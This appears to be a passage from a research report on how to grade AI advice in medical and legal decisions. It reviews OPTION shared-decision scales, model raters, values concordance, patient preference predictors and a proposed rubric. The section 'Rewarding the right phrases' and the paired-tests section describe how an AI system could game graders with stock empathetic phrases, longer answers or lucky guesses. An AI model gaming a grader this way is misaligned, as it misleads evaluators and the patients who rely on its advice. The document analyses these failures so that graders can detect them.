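The older version, OPTION-12, has 12 items with the same 0 to 4 scoring, so the maximum is 48 before rescaling to 100. It scores only what the doctor does and gives no credit for responding well when the patient takes the lead. According to *Shared Decision‐Making and Body Mass Index in Australian Antenatal Care*, raters score the decision in which the clinician involved the patient most, so the score reflects the best part of a visit.

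Barr, O'Malley and colleagues (2015), in *The psychometric properties of Observer OPTION5*, explain why the developers shortened OPTION-12. Critics had complained that it paid too little attention to eliciting preferences. Raters found 12 items tiring to track, and some of the behaviours hardly ever occurred. For example, in a Peruvian study, *Clinicians’ Involvement of Patients in Decision Making*, every consultation scored 0 on the item about asking how involved the patient wants to be in the decision.

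OPTION-5 has no item for whether the clinician asks how involved the patient wants to be in the decision. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing doctors, since an item that they all fail doesn't help to compare them. The omission is a greater loss for grading AI systems, because they could easily ask, and the answer matters for patients who would rather let someone they trust decide.

The two versions are not interchangeable. Their scores correlated at 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match) in Barr's study and at only 0.47 in *Psychometric properties of the German version of Observer OPTION5* (Kölker, Topp and colleagues, 2018).

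### What doctors usually score

Most doctors score very low. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?* (Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies that used one of the two versions. In the 21 studies of general practitioners without special training, average scores ranged from 1.5 to 57.2, with a median of 16. A doctor who made only a minimal effort on every item would score 25.

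Scores were no better in recent studies than in older ones, and longer consultations did not score higher. Training and decision aids raised scores by about 12 points on average across seven studies.

Some visits involve no preference-sensitive decision, so a low score isn't always a sign of poor care. But this can't fully explain low scores. In the 79 recordings Kölker and colleagues used, the patients faced a treatment decision, mostly about diabetes, back pain or depression, and the average score was still only 11.8. Neither rater gave a 4 on any item.

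Observer OPTION scores change when doctors change what they do. Barr and colleagues scored recordings from a trial of a decision aid for emergency patients with chest pain. The average score was 9.8 in ordinary care and 45.0 with the aid, although the recordings with the aid were only about two minutes longer. Raters could presumably tell when a doctor was using the aid, which may have raised those scores a little.

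### How well human raters agree

Two raters scored all 311 consultations in the study by Barr and colleagues. Their intraclass correlation, which equals 1 if two raters always give identical scores, was 0.67. One rater's scores averaged about 9 points higher than the other's. This difference is about three-quarters of the 12-point gain from training and decision aids, so a study that used a strict rater before the training and a lenient one afterwards could show an improvement even if the consultations had not changed.

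Raters also agreed most on scores near 0 and least on scores around 50. It's easier to agree that a doctor never mentioned a choice than to agree on whether an effort to involve the patient was moderate or skilled.

Kölker and colleagues found a higher intraclass correlation, 0.82. They suggest that their raters agreed more because most of the consultations dealt with one main decision. But much of the gap may arise because their figure is apparently for the average of two raters' scores, which is more reliable than one rater's score. The usual conversion gives about 0.7 for a single rater.

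Raters can agree on the total score and still disagree on individual items. On item 1, one German rater gave 0 in 38% of consultations and the other in 77%, even though both had taken the same six-hour training. The raters in Barr's study agreed least on item 2 (kappa 0.21), which they said was hard to score, and next least on item 5 (0.37). The low figure for item 5 is more worrying because it's the only item that depends on what the doctor does with the patient's preferences. The German raters agreed much more on item 5 (0.73), so the problem may be the training or the consultations rather than the item itself.

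### Language models as raters of OPTION-5

Human raters are slow and expensive, so the scale has mostly been used in research. In *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making*, Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could replace human raters. They used 287 transcripts of 12 surgeons talking to women about operations for early breast cancer. The recordings came from a trial of conversation aids, and many of the surgeons had been trained to use one, so the average score was unusually high at 54.

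The researchers chose a prompt using 40 of the transcripts and tested six models on the other 247. The best prompt contained the manual's descriptions and examples and asked for scores on all five items at once. GPT-4o's total scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the average of two human raters' scores. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the other four models, two of which were from the Llama family.

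| Item | Two human raters | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Options | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2. Support | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 3. Information | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 4. Eliciting preferences | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5. Integrating preferences | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| **Total score** | **0.77** | **0.64** | **0.59** |

Both models did worst on item 1. The failure on item 3 was the most surprising, because the human raters agreed on that item more than on any other.

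The way the researchers combined scores may be partly responsible. They split each transcript into segments of 120 lines, had the model score passages in each, and averaged the nonzero scores. Suppose a surgeon explains the options very well once, for a 4, and later mentions them twice in passing, for a 1 each time. Her average is 2, but without the later mentions it would have been 4. Surgeons probably return to the options throughout a consultation, so this could distort items 1 and 3 in particular. Taking the highest score for each item, as the manual recommends when a decision spans several visits, would avoid the problem.

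Splitting the transcript also affects item 5. The average consultation was 488 lines long, or about four segments. If a woman says in the first segment that she most wants to avoid a second operation, and the surgeon recommends lumpectomy in the last, a model that processes one segment at a time can't detect the conflict. It can only score whether the surgeon sounds as if she is considering preferences.

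Selvaraj and colleagues argue that no model could be expected to exceed 0.77, the correlation between the two human raters, and that GPT-4o therefore reached 83% of the maximum. This ceiling is too low. They compared the models with the average of the two raters, and averaging cancels out some of each rater's errors. If those errors are independent, a third human rater as good as the first two would correlate with the average at

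$$\frac{0.77}{\sqrt{(1+0.77)/2}} \approx 0.82$$

and a perfect rater at

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.77}{1+0.77}} \approx 0.93$$

GPT-4o's 0.64 is 78% of the first figure and 69% of the second. GPT-4o did fairly well but had more room to improve than the paper suggests.

GPT-4o also scored about 6 points out of 100 higher than the human raters. That matters little for ranking consultations but would matter if a clinic set a pass mark. When the researchers averaged each surgeon's consultations, the correlations rose to 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Gemini. Models like these may therefore be better at describing a surgeon's habits than at grading a single consultation, although 12 surgeons are too few to be sure.

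Both models are now old. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.76 with the human raters' consensus. That study used a different scale, which includes empathy, so its result can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's. Some conversations are also harder to grade than others. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) points out that much of the earlier research used simulated, scripted or narrow conversations, while real pediatric surgery consultations are fragmented and involve several speakers.

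### Small open models and OPTION-12

Hospitals may not want to send recordings of patients to an outside company, so *Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)* (Wit, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The models scored transcripts of Dutch consultations about melanoma, a skin cancer, on OPTION-12.

The three general-purpose models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral) did better than the two medical ones, whose output often contained made-up content or didn't follow instructions. Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) agreed most closely with the human scores (correlation 0.51).

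This was a pilot, and the numbers are unstable. A conference abstract from the same project, *Measuring the practice and implementation of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, gives a preliminary correlation of 0.83 for the same Gemma model. The project has only 26 consultations, 11 of which were used to develop the prompts. According to the abstract, Mistral agreed with the human raters on four of the 12 items, and Gemma and Llama on three each, so a model can evidently have a fairly high overall correlation with the raters and still disagree with them on most items.

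Wit and colleagues found that the models had trouble following the order of events, working out who said what, and basing their scores on evidence in the transcript. All three matter for this scale. If a patient brings up an alternative and the model attributes it to the doctor, the doctor gets undeserved credit. A question about preferences means less if it comes before the patient has heard the options. Conversations with an AI system should be easier to grade in one respect, since the transcript shows who wrote each message.

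### Good conduct and a good choice

OPTION-5 avoids the main fault of the invented breast cancer rubric, which ranked recommending lumpectomy above asking about the woman's priorities. Under OPTION-5, asking would score higher, because it earns points on item 4 and naming an operation earns none by itself. A surgeon who never mentions lumpectomy would also score lower, and the rater would not have to decide which operation was better.

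Some evidence suggests that the scores don't favour one decision over another. Stephen, Matuluko and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide*, scored 53 consultations in which staff invited patients to join a clinical trial. The average score was 27.7, and scores did not differ significantly between the 37 people who agreed and the 16 who declined. These groups are small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Staff described the treatments in all 53 consultations but explored the patient's preferences in only 17.

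A consultation can still score well when it ends in the wrong recommendation. Suppose the urologist hears the man's answer but says that monitoring seems to suit him, and asks if she got that right. Her words still match the manual's example of a moderate effort, so a rater who goes by the phrasing would again give her 60. A rater who compares her advice with his answer should give 0 on item 5, which lowers the score to 50. Her question gives him a chance to object, but an anxious patient may agree anyway.

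Item 5 is worth 20 points, so a doctor who handled the first four items perfectly and then ignored everything the patient said would still score 80, five times the median for general practitioners.

Conversely, a surgeon who tells this man to have the operation and says nothing else scores 0, even though surgery suits his priorities. That is fair as a grade for conduct, because the surgeon was right by luck and might tell the next man the same thing. Assessing whether the choice fits the patient requires a separate measure.

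OPTION-5 is also a weak test of medical accuracy. Item 3 covers the options "that are considered reasonable", but a rater without medical training may not notice that the urologist left out radiotherapy or gave double the true risk of leakage. Criteria written by doctors can catch such errors.

### Rewarding the right phrases

Any scale that grades what a doctor says can end up rewarding set phrases. OPTION-5 is vulnerable to this because its scoring guide defines the levels partly by wording, with a 2 for "basic phrases or sentences" and a 3 for "substantive" ones. Item 2 is the easiest to exploit. An AI system could open every conversation with the same warm paragraph about helping the patient understand the options, and earn up to 20 of the 100 points before learning anything about the patient.

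A study of orthodontic advice shows how set phrases can get into a rubric. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, had three orthodontists rate the answers that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to 60 invented patients, in English and Turkish. The orthodontists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including patient-centredness.

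In a trial run, the raters' average scores for patient-centredness differed by as much as 1.6 points, and only two of the three raters had considered it relevant to rate. The researchers then added concrete signs of patient-centredness, including phrases typical of shared decision-making and the absence of paternalistic ones such as "just trust your doctor". This is a sensible way to make raters more consistent, but it also makes the score depend more on wording. Even with these signs, reliability was only moderate, at about 0.55 for the three raters' average.

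Suppose a woman who is getting married in four months wants nothing visible on her teeth in the photos, and asks which treatment to start. One answer congratulates her on the wedding, says the decision is hers and they can work through it together, and recommends metal braces. Another tells her to choose clear aligners or wait until after the wedding, because metal braces would show. The first answer contains phrases that count as involving the patient, and its mention of the wedding also counts towards a separate score for personalisation. Only the second bases its recommendation on what she said. An attentive orthodontist might still prefer the second answer, but one who relied on the listed signs would not.

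Patient-centredness had the lowest average score of the six qualities, 3.27. Ozcan and Allaf conclude that models treat patients as recipients of information instead of partners in a decision. That may be true, but some of the invented patients had problems, such as pain or mouth ulcers, that may have left little to decide, and shared-decision phrases would have sounded odd there. As on ClinConsensus, each model gave only one reply, so it never had to act on a patient's answer.

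Longer answers also scored higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.43 for patient-centredness and 0.75 for the average of all six qualities. Gemini's English answers were about twice as long as Claude's, but the two models' patient-centredness scores did not differ significantly. After adjusting for length, Gemini scored slightly lower than Claude. Longer answers may well be more helpful, but they have more room for reassuring phrases.

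The models in Basu's experiment already acknowledged patients' values far more reliably than they changed their advice, so graders have little reason to reward acknowledgment more. They can reward it less by giving points for a promise to consider the patient's wishes only if the recommendation reflects those wishes.

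## Using the person's own choices as the answer key

A doctor can score well on Observer OPTION and still recommend a treatment that doesn't suit the patient. Researchers who study decision aids therefore also measure concordance, the degree to which the option a person chooses or receives matches their stated values. The answer key then comes from the patient instead of a panel of doctors, so the hard part is finding out what the patient values.

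### How decision quality instruments compute concordance

Karen Sepucha and her colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital developed questionnaires called decision quality instruments for several common treatment decisions. Mass General's *Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2014) explains the one for people with worn joints, who can have a joint replacement or rely on treatments such as exercise and painkillers. Patients rate how much various goals matter to them, report how much their doctors involved them in the decision, and answer factual questions, such as how many people in 100 have a serious complication within three months of surgery (about 4). Patients who get these questions wrong may want a treatment because of a misunderstanding.

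The simplest way to compute concordance is to ask which treatment the patient wanted and check whether they got it. Patients who are unsure count as mismatches. The other method uses two of the goals, which patients rate from 0 to 10, to predict whether they would have surgery:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.25 + 0.584\,a - 0.229\,s + 0.968\,h$$

$a$ is the importance of not being limited in what you can do, $s$ is the importance of avoiding surgery, and $h$ is 1 for a hip and 0 for a knee. The matching treatment is surgery if the predicted probability $p$ is above 0.5 and no surgery if it is below 0.5. The table applies the formula to four invented patients.

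| Joint | Not being limited | Avoiding surgery | Predicted probability of surgery | Matching treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 9 | 2 | 63% | Surgery |
| Knee | 9 | 8 | 31% | No surgery |
| Knee | 10 | 10 | 33% | No surgery |
| Hip | 10 | 10 | 57% | Surgery |

The last two patients gave identical ratings but have opposite answer keys. This is partly justified, because about 90 in 100 people have less pain after a hip replacement, compared with 80 in 100 after a knee replacement. But a hip patient who gives activity a 10 is always matched to surgery, however much she wants to avoid it.

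This happens because Sepucha's team fitted the formula to the treatments patients received. The "right" treatment is therefore the one that people with similar ratings usually had. If surgeons had talked many of those people into an operation, the formula would treat an operation as a good match for the next patient like them.

Concordance can be high even when patients' goals have no influence on treatment. According to Mass General's *Decision Quality*, people with coronary artery disease who felt strongly about not being cut open were just as likely to have bypass surgery as people who didn't. When goals don't help predict treatment, a formula of this kind can only predict the more common treatment for everyone. If 80% of patients had that treatment, concordance would be 80%. The 89% concordance that *Measuring decision quality* reports for breast cancer surgery should therefore be compared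 with the share of women who had the more common operation.

### Different definitions and adjusted values

Sepucha et al. (2013) found no consensus on how to measure decision quality. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, a review of earlier reviews, shows how much the definitions differ. One requires only that the chosen option match the patient's values, while another also requires that the patient be well informed and that the choice be carried out. A woman who misunderstands the risks but happens to pick the operation that matches her values would meet only the first definition.

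*Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* uses fixed rules instead of a fitted formula. If a man says only bowel problems had "a lot of influence" on his decision, either surgery or active surveillance (a form of monitoring) counts as concordant. If any other side effect had a lot of influence, only surveillance counts.

Under these rules, the man who dreads his cancer spreading and would rather wear a pad than have bowel trouble could choose surgery or surveillance, and either choice would be concordant. If he added that urinary leakage also mattered a lot to him, though less than spread, surgery would become discordant. The rules cover only his worries about side effects, not the fear of spread that makes him want treatment.

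The timing of the questions is another problem. Patients normally complete the full joint instrument after the decision, and a US quality measure based on it suggests surveying them one to six months after surgery. People often adjust their stated values to fit a choice they have already made, so someone who had misgivings about a knee replacement may later say, sincerely, that he never much minded the idea of an operation. This makes the choice look like a better match for the patient's values than it was. In Mass General's data, patients gave similar ratings when asked again about four weeks later, but they may have already adjusted their values before the first survey.

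An AI system could avoid much of this problem by recording what a person wants before recommending anything. Mass General also offers a shorter worksheet with questions about goals that a person can answer before deciding.

### What decision aids change

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues for the research network Cochrane, combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. People who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as those who received usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 30 in 100 people would make such a choice with usual care, about 52 would do so with an aid.

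Stacey and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as moderate. Only 21 of the trials, with 9,377 people, contributed to it, which Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* gives as the reason for the rating. The outcome also combines being informed with choosing according to one's values. Decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100, so some of the improvement may come from better knowledge rather than from choices that better match people's values.

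The part of a decision aid that explicitly asks people to weigh what matters to them seems to have a smaller effect. *Clarifying Values* combined trials of such exercises. They reduced choices that conflicted with people's values by 4 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 6) compared with no exercise or a less explicit one.

The findings on regret are harder to reconcile. Sepucha's team found that patients whose treatment matched their goals had less regret and more confidence in their decision. But the Cochrane review found, with high certainty, that decision aids made no difference to regret. If a better match reduces regret, aids that improve the match should reduce it too. The effect may be too small to detect, or patients who are happy with their treatment may describe their goals to fit it. The second explanation is another reason to ask about values early.

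### Discrete choice experiments

The hip patient who rated both goals 10 didn't say which she would give up for the other. A discrete choice experiment makes people reveal such trade-offs by having them choose between hypothetical options. This invented question is for someone with cancer:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival | 3 years | 2 years |
| Chance of living at least 10 years | 5% | 20% |
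| Limits on daily activities | Mild | Moderate |
| Cost to the patient | $10,000 | $2,000 |

A patient who chooses B values the higher chance of long-term survival and the $8,000 saving together more than an extra year of expected survival and milder limits. Either the money or the long-term chance could have decided the choice, so researchers ask many such questions with different combinations of features, then estimate a weight for each feature. They often use the same kind of formula as ValuePrism, with features of the treatments in place of ethical principles, so the weights describe a patient instead of a model or a panel of doctors.

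Values clarification exercises can help people even if they don't notice it. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that adapts its questions to a person's earlier answers. The exercise made people's choices fit their values better, but they did not feel any clearer about what they valued. Asking users whether they feel clear about their values would therefore be a poor way to grade an AI system.

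A lawyer could ask similar questions about money, such as whether the client with the $120,000 settlement offer would prefer $80,000 for certain or an even chance of gaining $280,000 or losing $20,000. If she prefers the $80,000 and cares only about money, she should accept the $120,000. Graders can then use her answer as the key for the lawyer's advice, without assuming how cautious she is.

### Predicting a person's next choice

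In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could learn a patient's preferences from answers to questions about treatments. They created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

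The model was right 70.5% of the time when every patient's examples came from the same 28 questions and 69.9% when the researchers picked the questions at random, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate experiment, accuracy was only 53% with five examples and 64% with ten, and adding more helped little. Predictions were also more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously, so easy questions can raise the average even if the model does badly on the close trade-offs that preference-sensitive decisions often involve.

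*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, covered patients with more varied preferences. Each of 605 synthetic kidney patients made six choices between transplants that differed in the waiting time and in how long the kidney would work normally or at a low level. GPT-4 predicted one of each patient's choices based on that patient's other answers.

| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions | 95% interval |
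|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0–78.8% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7–81.3% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7–83.0% |

Four more answers from each patient raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, or about 27 of the 605 patients. Most of its other correct predictions may reflect what people generally prefer. Comparing these results with predictions made without any of the patient's answers would show how much those answers helped.

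The synthetic patients also limit what the study shows. Cheng and colleagues generated the kidney patients' choices from a statistical model with some built-in randomness, so even a perfect predictor would make mistakes. Synthetic patients can't misread a question, get tired or change their minds after talking to their families.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but this task may not need a newer one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports a survey on what should matter most when hospitals allocate donated hearts. Language models that could read participants' written explanations predicted their choices no better than a weighted sum of the features. The study was about public policy, not the participants' own treatment, but it suggests trying a simple formula first. A patient can also inspect and correct the weights in a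 formula more easily than the workings of a language model.

### The personalised patient preference predictor

Some patients can't answer questions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive.

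An older proposal would predict such a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal, in 2014. Critics objected that a person's wishes may differ from those of her demographic group. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, which is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaires or answers to a discrete choice experiment. It would also estimate how certain she was and how she would want others to decide for her.

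Researchers usually compare an AI's accuracy with that of human surrogates, typically relatives who decide for the patient. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review for the claim that surrogates are rarely right more than 68% of the time. Researchers don't use this figure consistently. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an early report of the GPT-4 cancer study, puts caregivers' accuracy at 50% and so concludes that GPT-4 beats them, while the later paper calls GPT-4's accuracy of roughly 70% comparable to that of surrogates. The surrogate and GPT-4 figures also come from different tasks, because relatives in such studies often predict decisions about life support, while GPT-4 predicted choices between cancer treatments.

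Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that a similar system using other machine-learning methods was up to 70.6% accurate. Its developers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the P4.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to represent them in planning their future care and agreed with it 86.7% of the time. If each person gave one verdict, that would be 13 of the 15, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 96%. Agreement is also an easier test than prediction, because people may accept a plausible answer that they would not have chosen on their own.

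The National University of Singapore is building on that prototype. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the new system presents people with scenarios to learn how they weigh length of life, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It allows for these priorities to change with the situation. It is meant to show which values led to each recommendation and point out inconsistencies, so users can correct it while they still can.

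### Objections to preference predictors

One objection is that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons, and a language model only reproduces patterns. Earp and colleagues reply that people don't demand this understanding from relatives. If a grandfather said he wouldn't want treatment if he were in a long coma, his family can respect that without knowing why. This is a good answer when the patient has said what he wants, but a weaker one when a model has to infer it, because knowing his reasons would help show whether the inference applies to the new situation.

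Privacy is another concern, since few people write emails expecting a hospital to use them. Earp and colleagues would ask for consent in advance, let people exclude sources and run the model on local computers. But someone who lost capacity without hearing of such a system can't have agreed to it, and Earp and colleagues did not settle in their first paper whether others could consent for her. Many people also present a flattering version of themselves on social media, though Earp and colleagues say people may do the same when they discuss future care with a doctor.

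A model can also fall back on majority views when it has little information about the patient. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* warns that systems trained on whole populations may misrepresent people with minority values, and suggests that individual models would do better. But an individual model starts from a general one, so someone with unusual values and few written records could still get the majority's answer.

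*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) turns this problem into a dilemma. If a patient has written about the treatment she would want, her family should read her own words, with their date and context. If she hasn't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while imitating her style, so its guess looks more personal than it is. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and presents them word for word.

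The dilemma is persuasive when the model is trained on emails, but it leaves out evidence that is useful only in combination. In a discrete choice experiment, none of a patient's 28 answers states what she would choose in the next question, yet together they help predict it. Her family couldn't easily make that prediction by reading her answers. This supports using people's actual trade-offs, though a simple formula might predict their choices as well as a language model.

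Predictions for incapacitated patients also cannot be fully checked. Even if a patient recovers, the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues suggest asking healthy people about hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers with predictions from relatives and models. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it only measures how well each method predicts hypothetical answers. A man with early prostate cancer can say what he wants, and a good adviser should ask him even if a predictor is usually right.

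### Rubrics learned from one person's writing

A grader could also try to learn a person's criteria from their past writing. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PARL, which turns someone's old texts into a personal rubric. A language model reads the texts and proposes criteria, and PARL keeps only those that the texts consistently meet. During training, the model earns a reward for criteria that score the person's own writing above AI imitations of it.

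Qiu and colleagues tested PARL on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. The table shows how often different texts met every criterion in the person's rubric under one of PARL's two main versions.

| Kind of text | Person's own text | Best AI imitation | AI text without the person's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
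| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics detected generic AI writing well but were much worse at distinguishing people's own writing from the best imitations of it. Training still required the comparison with imitations. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model only for criteria that the person's own text met, it learned to write criteria that almost any review would pass. Like "acknowledges the patient's preferences", those criteria were useless for telling answers apart.

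### Do past tastes carry over to serious decisions?

Qiu and colleagues also took a model trained on Amazon reviews and tested it on people who review CDs and vinyl records. It again produced rubrics that distinguished these people's writing from AI text. But it wrote each rubric from that reviewer's past texts about music, so the test showed that the method works for new people in a similar field, but didn't test whether a person's tastes carry over from one subject to another.

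A person's taste in writing seems unlikely to predict how he would weigh medical trade-offs. If the man with prostate cancer has written 200 record reviews, they may show that he likes short sentences and dislikes exaggeration, but they won't show that he would rather wear a pad than have bowel trouble. He may once have messaged a friend about how badly his father suffered when cancer spread to his bones. That message would be more relevant than all the reviews, but PARL would probably discard it because PARL keeps only criteria that apply across his texts. Marchegiani's search tool would be more likely to find it.

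Even a relevant statement may be out of date. Some critics of the P4 argue that people are often poor at predicting what they will want when they are ill. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives and written instructions face the same difficulty. That is a reasonable defence when the patient can't speak, but it doesn't justify relying on old messages when the system could ask the patient directly.

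Researchers could test whether the tastes people show in their writing carry over to medical choices. They could collect past writing from people who have just received a diagnosis and have them complete a discrete choice experiment before they see a specialist. If rubrics based on the writing predicted those choices better than guessing the most popular option, that would be evidence that some tastes carry over. Without such evidence, a grader could use a personal rubric to judge whether an answer has the tone and length the man likes, but not whether it recommends the right treatment.

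## A rubric that credits eliciting and respecting values

Observer OPTION measures how well a doctor involves a patient, and concordance measures whether the choice fits the patient's values. Either can be high while the other is low, so a grader of preference-sensitive advice needs both, along with expert checks on safety and accuracy. The design below combines them in four parts: a gate, credit for useful questions, conditional criteria and an explanation of the trade-off. It is a proposal based on evidence about existing tools, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

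The design needs a conversation, which a simulated patient or client can provide. The test designer writes a profile of what this person values. DLawBench's clients have no such profile. The simulated person reveals a value only if the system asks about it. The grader sees the whole profile and can check the advice against it.

### The gate

An answer passes the gate if it recommends an acceptable option and contains no dangerous error. Otherwise the whole answer scores zero. For the man with early prostate cancer, doctors would list monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy as acceptable, and would fail an answer that says he will die without surgery. For the client with the $120,000 offer, accepting, refusing and making a counter-offer are all acceptable, but an answer fails if it says her lawyer can settle without her consent.

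Experts should exclude an option only for reasons that don't depend on the patient's values, because no later part of the rubric can restore an option that the gate rejects.

### Questions that could change the advice

A question earns credit if two plausible answers to it would lead to different recommendations. Before adding a question to the list, the author writes down both answers and the option each one supports.

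| Question | Person | Advice if yes | Advice if no | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would bowel trouble bother you more than leaking urine? | Man who dreads the cancer spreading | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Yes |
| Are you comfortable risking a loss for a better average result? | Client with $50,000 | Trial | Settle | Yes |
| Is it worth $10,000 to you to keep the dispute private? | Company with $10 million | Settle | Trial | Yes |
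| Is it worth $10,000 to you to keep the dispute private? | Cautious client with $50,000 | Settle | Settle | No |

Asking about privacy matters for the company because the company's two options are worth almost the same. The cautious client should settle no matter how she answers, so asking her only takes up time. A question also earns no credit if the person has already answered it or if the system asks it before explaining the options.

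### Conditional criteria

The correct answer to a conditional criterion depends on what the person has said they want. The author can state the relevant values next to each criterion.

| What the person has said | Criterion |
|---|---|
| He most fears the cancer spreading, and would rather wear a pad than have bowel trouble | Names surgery as the option that suits him best |
| He would accept a higher chance of spread to avoid or put off side effects, and regular tests don't worry him | Names monitoring as the option that suits him best |
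| He wants a lower chance of spread and most wants to avoid leaking urine, and would mind bowel trouble less | Names radiotherapy as the option that suits him best |
| She has $50,000, can't afford a loss and cares only about money | Advises settling instead of going to trial |
| She has $50,000 and would give up $80,000 of a settlement for a day in court | Advises going to trial |

These criteria meet PRBench's writing rules. Most readers would agree on whether an answer names surgery as the best option, and the grader doesn't have to work out what the man wants or which treatment fits.

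The program that runs the test should select the row that matches the profile, so that the grader never has to decide whether a condition applies. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training grader credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 32.9% of these cases, the criterion had two required parts and the grader accepted an answer with only one. A criterion such as "asks about his fears and, if he dreads spread, recommends surgery" would be prone to this mistake. In another 17.9%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made. An answer that discusses surgery at length without recommending it could get credit this way, so the criteria require the answer to name the best option.

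Some cases are too close for a conditional criterion. For the company that cares only about money, an error of about three percentage points in the odds reverses the advice. A rubric author who can't estimate the odds that precisely should accept either recommendation and require the answer to say that the options are nearly equal.

### Explaining the trade-off

The last part gives credit for telling the person what they would give up. For surgery, one criterion could be stating that about 13 more men in 100 wear pads by year 12 after surgery than on monitoring. For settling, it could be stating that the client gives up an even chance of winning $300,000. A system can't earn these points by repeating the person's words, because the facts come from outside the conversation.

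Another criterion could require the answer to name a preference that would change the advice, for example by saying that radiotherapy would suit the man better if he minded leaking urine more than bowel trouble. This would give him a chance to notice if the system has misunderstood him.

The four parts could combine into a score like this:

$$s = G \times M \times (0.4 + 0.3\,Q + 0.3\,T)$$

$G$ is 1 if the answer passes the gate, and $M$ is 1 if the recommendation matches the profile; each is 0 otherwise. $Q$ is the share of the listed questions that the system asked, and $T$ is the share of the trade-off criteria that it met. The weights are arbitrary, but the multiplication is essential because it stops good questions and explanations from making up for the wrong recommendation.

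On the invented prostate rubric, the answer that asked about the man's priorities and recommended surgery scored lowest, at 0.55. Under this section's rubric, it scores 1.0 if it asks every listed question and fully explains the trade-off, and both answers that recommend monitoring score 0.

### Paired tests

A system that never asks anything can still recommend the right option by luck. To detect this, a tester can run the same case with two opposed profiles and give credit only if both recommendations are right. A third run repeats the first profile with an irrelevant change, such as a different first name, and the advice should stay the same. A new job would not count as irrelevant, because leakage may matter more in some jobs than in others.

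The table shows how different systems would score if their errors in separate runs were independent.

| System | Two profiles scored singly | Both profiles right | Both right, and unmoved by the irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends monitoring | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses between two options at random | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Follows the person's values 80% of the time | 80% | 64% | 51% |
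| Starts with the right advice but reverses it after any change | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A system that always recommends monitoring would get half marks, which would be easy to mistake for partial skill. Scores in the middle of the range are ambiguous too. A system that gets 75% of single recommendations right could be right about both profiles in anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs. At 50%, it gives the same advice to both people in half of the pairs.

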